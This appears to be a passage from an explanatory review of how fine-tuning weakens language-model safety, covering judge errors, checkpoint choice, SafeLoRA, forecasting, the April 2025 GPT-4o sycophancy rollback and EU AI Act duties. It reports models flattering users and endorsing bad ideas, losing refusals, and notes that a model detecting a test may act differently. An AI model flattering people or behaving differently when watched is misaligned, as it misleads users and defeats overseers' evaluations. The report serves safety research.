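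For the Llama models, the average harm score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that someone with one model might have found the opposite. Temperature made no visible difference to the Mistral models. When the team tested the same model five times at 0.7, the score varied, generally more after fine-tuning than before. The hospital should therefore test at the temperature its website will use and ask each question more than once.

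In extra control runs, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human answers with the Llama model's own, then fine-tuned the model on them. This model was much less harmful than the one trained on the human answers, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was safer than the starting model. Both models were trained with the same LoRA method and compressed number format, so these can't explain most of the increase in harmfulness. This also fits the research on forgetting, in which models kept more of their old abilities when they learned from their own answers.

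### When the judge misreads the answer

Fine-tuning can also make safety measurements unreliable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Its accuracy rose from 78.2% to 86.9%, but its rate of harmful answers seemed to jump from 27.0% to 48.7%. When the team read the output, they found that the model had learned to answer almost everything, including harmful requests, with a single letter. These replies contained no harmful information, but Llama Guard marked many of them as unsafe, probably because its training data contained nothing like them.

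The effect is easy to reproduce on paper. Let p be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The reported rate is

reported = s·p + f·(1 − p)

With p = 0.05, s = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the reported rate is 6.4%. If fine-tuning makes the answers so odd that f rises to 0.40, the reported rate becomes 42.5%, although the model is no more harmful than before. Someone who knows s and f can solve for the true rate:

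p = (reported − f) / (s − f) = (0.425 − 0.40) / (0.9 − 0.40) = 0.05

To use this, the hospital would have staff mark a sample of the answers by hand and compare their marks with the judge's. It would need a fresh sample from the adapted model, because the judge's error rates may differ from those on the starting model.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure. They calculate the answers' perplexity, or how unpredictable the answers are to an older language model, GPT-2. The average rate of harm measured with Llama Guard rose with perplexity. They also suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the task, so that a model trained on multiple-choice questions is tested on harmful requests in that form. Such a test would be closer to how people will use the model, and a model that refuses harmful requests in ordinary conversation may not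 refuse them in the task's format.

Incoherence doesn't explain every rise, though. Nikkumbh and colleagues worried that the rise in harmful Korean answers might only reflect general damage to the model, since their fine-tuning had also lowered its score on its own task from 6.32 to 5.89. When they applied only a quarter of the weight change, they detected no loss of task performance, but the share of Korean answers that their classifier flagged still rose by an average of 4.0 points over three runs (uncertainty range 1.5 to 6.6). They then trained the model to summarise news, and the flagged share rose by 4.5 points even though its summaries clearly improved.

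Even a perfect judge can score only what the model does during the test, and a model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### Choosing which version to test

Training produces many versions of a model, one for each combination of settings and each pass through the data, and some are safer than others. Researchers studying safety loss often pick the settings more or less arbitrarily. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first choose the version that does best on the intended task, because that is the one people would use, and then measure its safety.

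The comparison covered four models and four tasks with checkable answers. Of the 16 chosen versions, 11 had a higher rate of harmful answers than the starting model and five had a lower one. Eight of the 11 increases were smaller than 3 points, and two of the three larger ones came from ARC training, where the judge was unreliable. Qwen-3-4B started with an unusually high rate of 27.0%, which fell to 8.5% after training on maths problems. Overall, the increase in harmful answers was smaller than after training on general instructions such as Alpaca and Dolly.

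The number of passes also mattered. Safety generally got worse during the first two and recovered later, though nobody has established why. Fraser and colleagues instead found that harm either stayed high or kept rising. The two studies used different tasks and settings, but Llama-3.2-1B became more harmful on average in both. A researcher who tested only after the first pass could overstate the lasting damage in one model and understate it in another.

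The way researchers choose which version of a model to evaluate can also determine whether a remedy seems to work. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training and uses the difference to define a set of safe directions. If a LoRA update departs too far from those directions, SafeLoRA projects it back onto them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate ordinary LoRA version with two SafeLoRA versions, the most accurate and the least harmful.

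The least harmful SafeLoRA version was safer than ordinary LoRA in 15 of 16 cases. That comparison favors SafeLoRA, because it uses the safest of many SafeLoRA versions but the most accurate LoRA version. When the most accurate version of each was used, SafeLoRA was less harmful in 11 cases and more harmful in five, though two of the 16 differences were too small to matter. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on science questions, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 69.9% and raised harmful answers from 3.6% to 6.7%. The method probably helps on average, but the hospital couldn't assume it would help with its own model.

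Comparing repairs is similarly difficult. *SafeTune* points out that some methods rerun fine-tuning from the starting model, while others begin with a fine-tuned model whose refusal rate may already have fallen by up to 64.5 points. A method that restores 30 points to a badly damaged model isn't necessarily better than one that restores 3 points to a model that had lost only 4.

### Forecasts of safety loss

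The hospital can run these tests only after it has paid for training. Researchers would like a score that can predict problems before training, and they have tried scoring the data, the starting model, and the fit between the two.

The simplest data score rates how harmful each example looks. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* works with HealthcareMagic, a collection of about 100,000 medical exchanges, and a safer subset of about 45,000. Its own method learns a weight for every example. "Bilevel" refers to one optimisation nested inside another. The inner one trains the model on the weighted data, and the outer one adjusts the weights according to how the trained model performs. This can catch examples that look harmless but cause damage, which a filter based on the text alone can't do.

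*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) selects examples that improve the intended task while limiting changes in behaviour elsewhere. It also computes an entanglement score, which indicates how many of the useful examples also affect that other behaviour. For a medical exam the score was 0.77, meaning most of the useful examples were entangled. Consistent with this, every competing selection method made the model less truthful on a standard test, and *SAFE-DRIFT* avoided much of that loss only by giving up some exam accuracy. On another task with less entanglement, it achieved the best task results and also improved the model's general knowledge.

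The hospital can use the score to judge whether choosing better data could solve the problem. But someone has to decide which behaviour to protect before computing the score. Training on code, for example, made a model better at Python but also increased its stereotyping, and a developer watching only for lost refusals would not have checked for stereotyping.

A score for the starting model could help a hospital that hasn't chosen one yet. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) change a model's weights at random and measure how far they can move before the model loses its safety, on the idea that a model with a wider safe region should withstand fine-tuning better. However, random changes as large as those from fine-tuning left Tiny Aya's refusals almost intact, while the fine-tuning itself weakened them. A model can therefore score well on such a test and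 still be vulnerable to the specific weight changes caused by fine-tuning on the hospital's data.

Predicting how adaptation will change a model's refusals requires information about both the training data and the model. Training on code reduced refusals by 0.3 points in one of SafeTune's models and by 64.5 points in another. A score that depends only on the data must give both models the same forecast, so it will be wrong by at least 32 points for one of them. Llama-3.1-8B answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on maths or exam questions, but up to 59% after training on general or coding instructions. A score that depends only on the model will be wrong by at least 28 points for one of these datasets.

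The similarity measure of Hsiung and colleagues and the overlap score from the curvature theory take both into account, but computing the similarity measure requires the developer's private safety data, and computing the overlap score requires the finished weights.

Chance also limits any forecast. If identical training can lead to 73% or 82% compliance depending on the seed, a score computed before training can't reliably be more precise than that. A score also has to be right more often than someone who always predicts that safety will decline. That prediction would have been right for 15 of SafeTune's 16 models, which refused less after fine-tuning, and for half of the 14 medical models in the robot test. A convincing trial would fix the score in advance and then apply it to models and datasets that its inventors had never used. Guo and colleagues did something close to this with two published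 rankings of examples, and fine-tuning on the examples ranked safest still removed most of Llama's refusals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a developer with far more resources than a hospital can miss a change in its own model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28 and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

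According to that account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose an honest answer earns 1.0 from the main reward and 0.5 from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering one earns 0.8 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.5w and 0.8 + 0.9w. The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.5, and above that training favours flattery. A developer could raise w in small steps without seeing much change and then pass 0.5.

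The update scored well on standard tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But the trial, like the new reward, roughly measured whether users were pleased, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too eager to please them. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured this kind of flattery, known as sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test and trial results were good. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat such problems as reasons to stop a release.

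A hospital that asks patients to rate its chatbot could make the same mistake. Models trained to sound warmer agreed more often with users' false beliefs, and frightened patients might rate such answers highly. The expert testers' unease suggests an inexpensive precaution. The hospital could let experienced nurses talk freely with the adapted model and take their doubts seriously even when every score has improved.

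### Who must test a modified model

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, a legal category that covers most large language models, to document how it trained and tested the model. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model for such risks, try to make it fail, and reduce the dangers they find. The law presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

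In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for when someone who fine-tunes such a model becomes a provider. The modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

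| Who changes the model | Duties under the rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| The original developer | Remains the provider throughout later updates |
| A modifier below the threshold | None as a model provider |
| A modifier above it, ordinary model | Must document the modification |
| A modifier above it, model with systemic risk | Must also evaluate the modified model and reduce systemic risks |

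The hospital would almost certainly fall in the second row. Other parts of the Act may still apply, because they concern the finished system rather than the model inside it. A chatbot that gives individual medical advice may count as a medical device, and if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it, the Act classifies it as high-risk. Whoever puts a high-risk system on the market must test it for accuracy and robustness, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by a year. The duties would probably not apply to a chatbot that only explains opening hours and how to prepare for a blood test, however much fine-tuning had changed which requests it refuses.

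### Does compute track behaviour?

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each weight and each token. By Meta's account, it trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which for the version with 8 billion weights gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

If the hospital fine-tunes that model on 10,000 consultations of 500 tokens each, going through the data three times, the model processes 15 million tokens. This uses a millionth of the original compute, and the hospital would need more than 300,000 times as much fine-tuning compute to reach the threshold.

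Training on the 100 harmless examples that caused the collapse took far less compute, about one part in 150 million of that used for pretraining, assuming 200 tokens per example and five passes. Editing weights directly can change behaviour with no further training, as the safety vector did in SafeTune's clinical model.

More training doesn't reliably change models in one direction. Harm fell with further passes over the training data in most of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models, but not in those of Fraser and colleagues. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared six training objectives, including supervised fine-tuning and several kinds of preference training, while holding the data, the model and the optimisation fixed. The resulting models were about equally robust to harmful prompts after little training, but with more training their robustness depended on the objective.

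The Commission's threshold is a proxy for significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, not a test for lost refusals, and large gains in capability usually take a lot of compute. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications would currently reach the threshold. A modifier can also estimate compute before training. A rule based on behaviour would need an agreed test, and the maths-trained Llama would have passed one existing test and failed another. *SafeTune* recommends measuring the safety of every deployed model instead of inferring it from the subject of its training data. The rules on general-purpose models don't require this of a hospital whose modification falls below the threshold.
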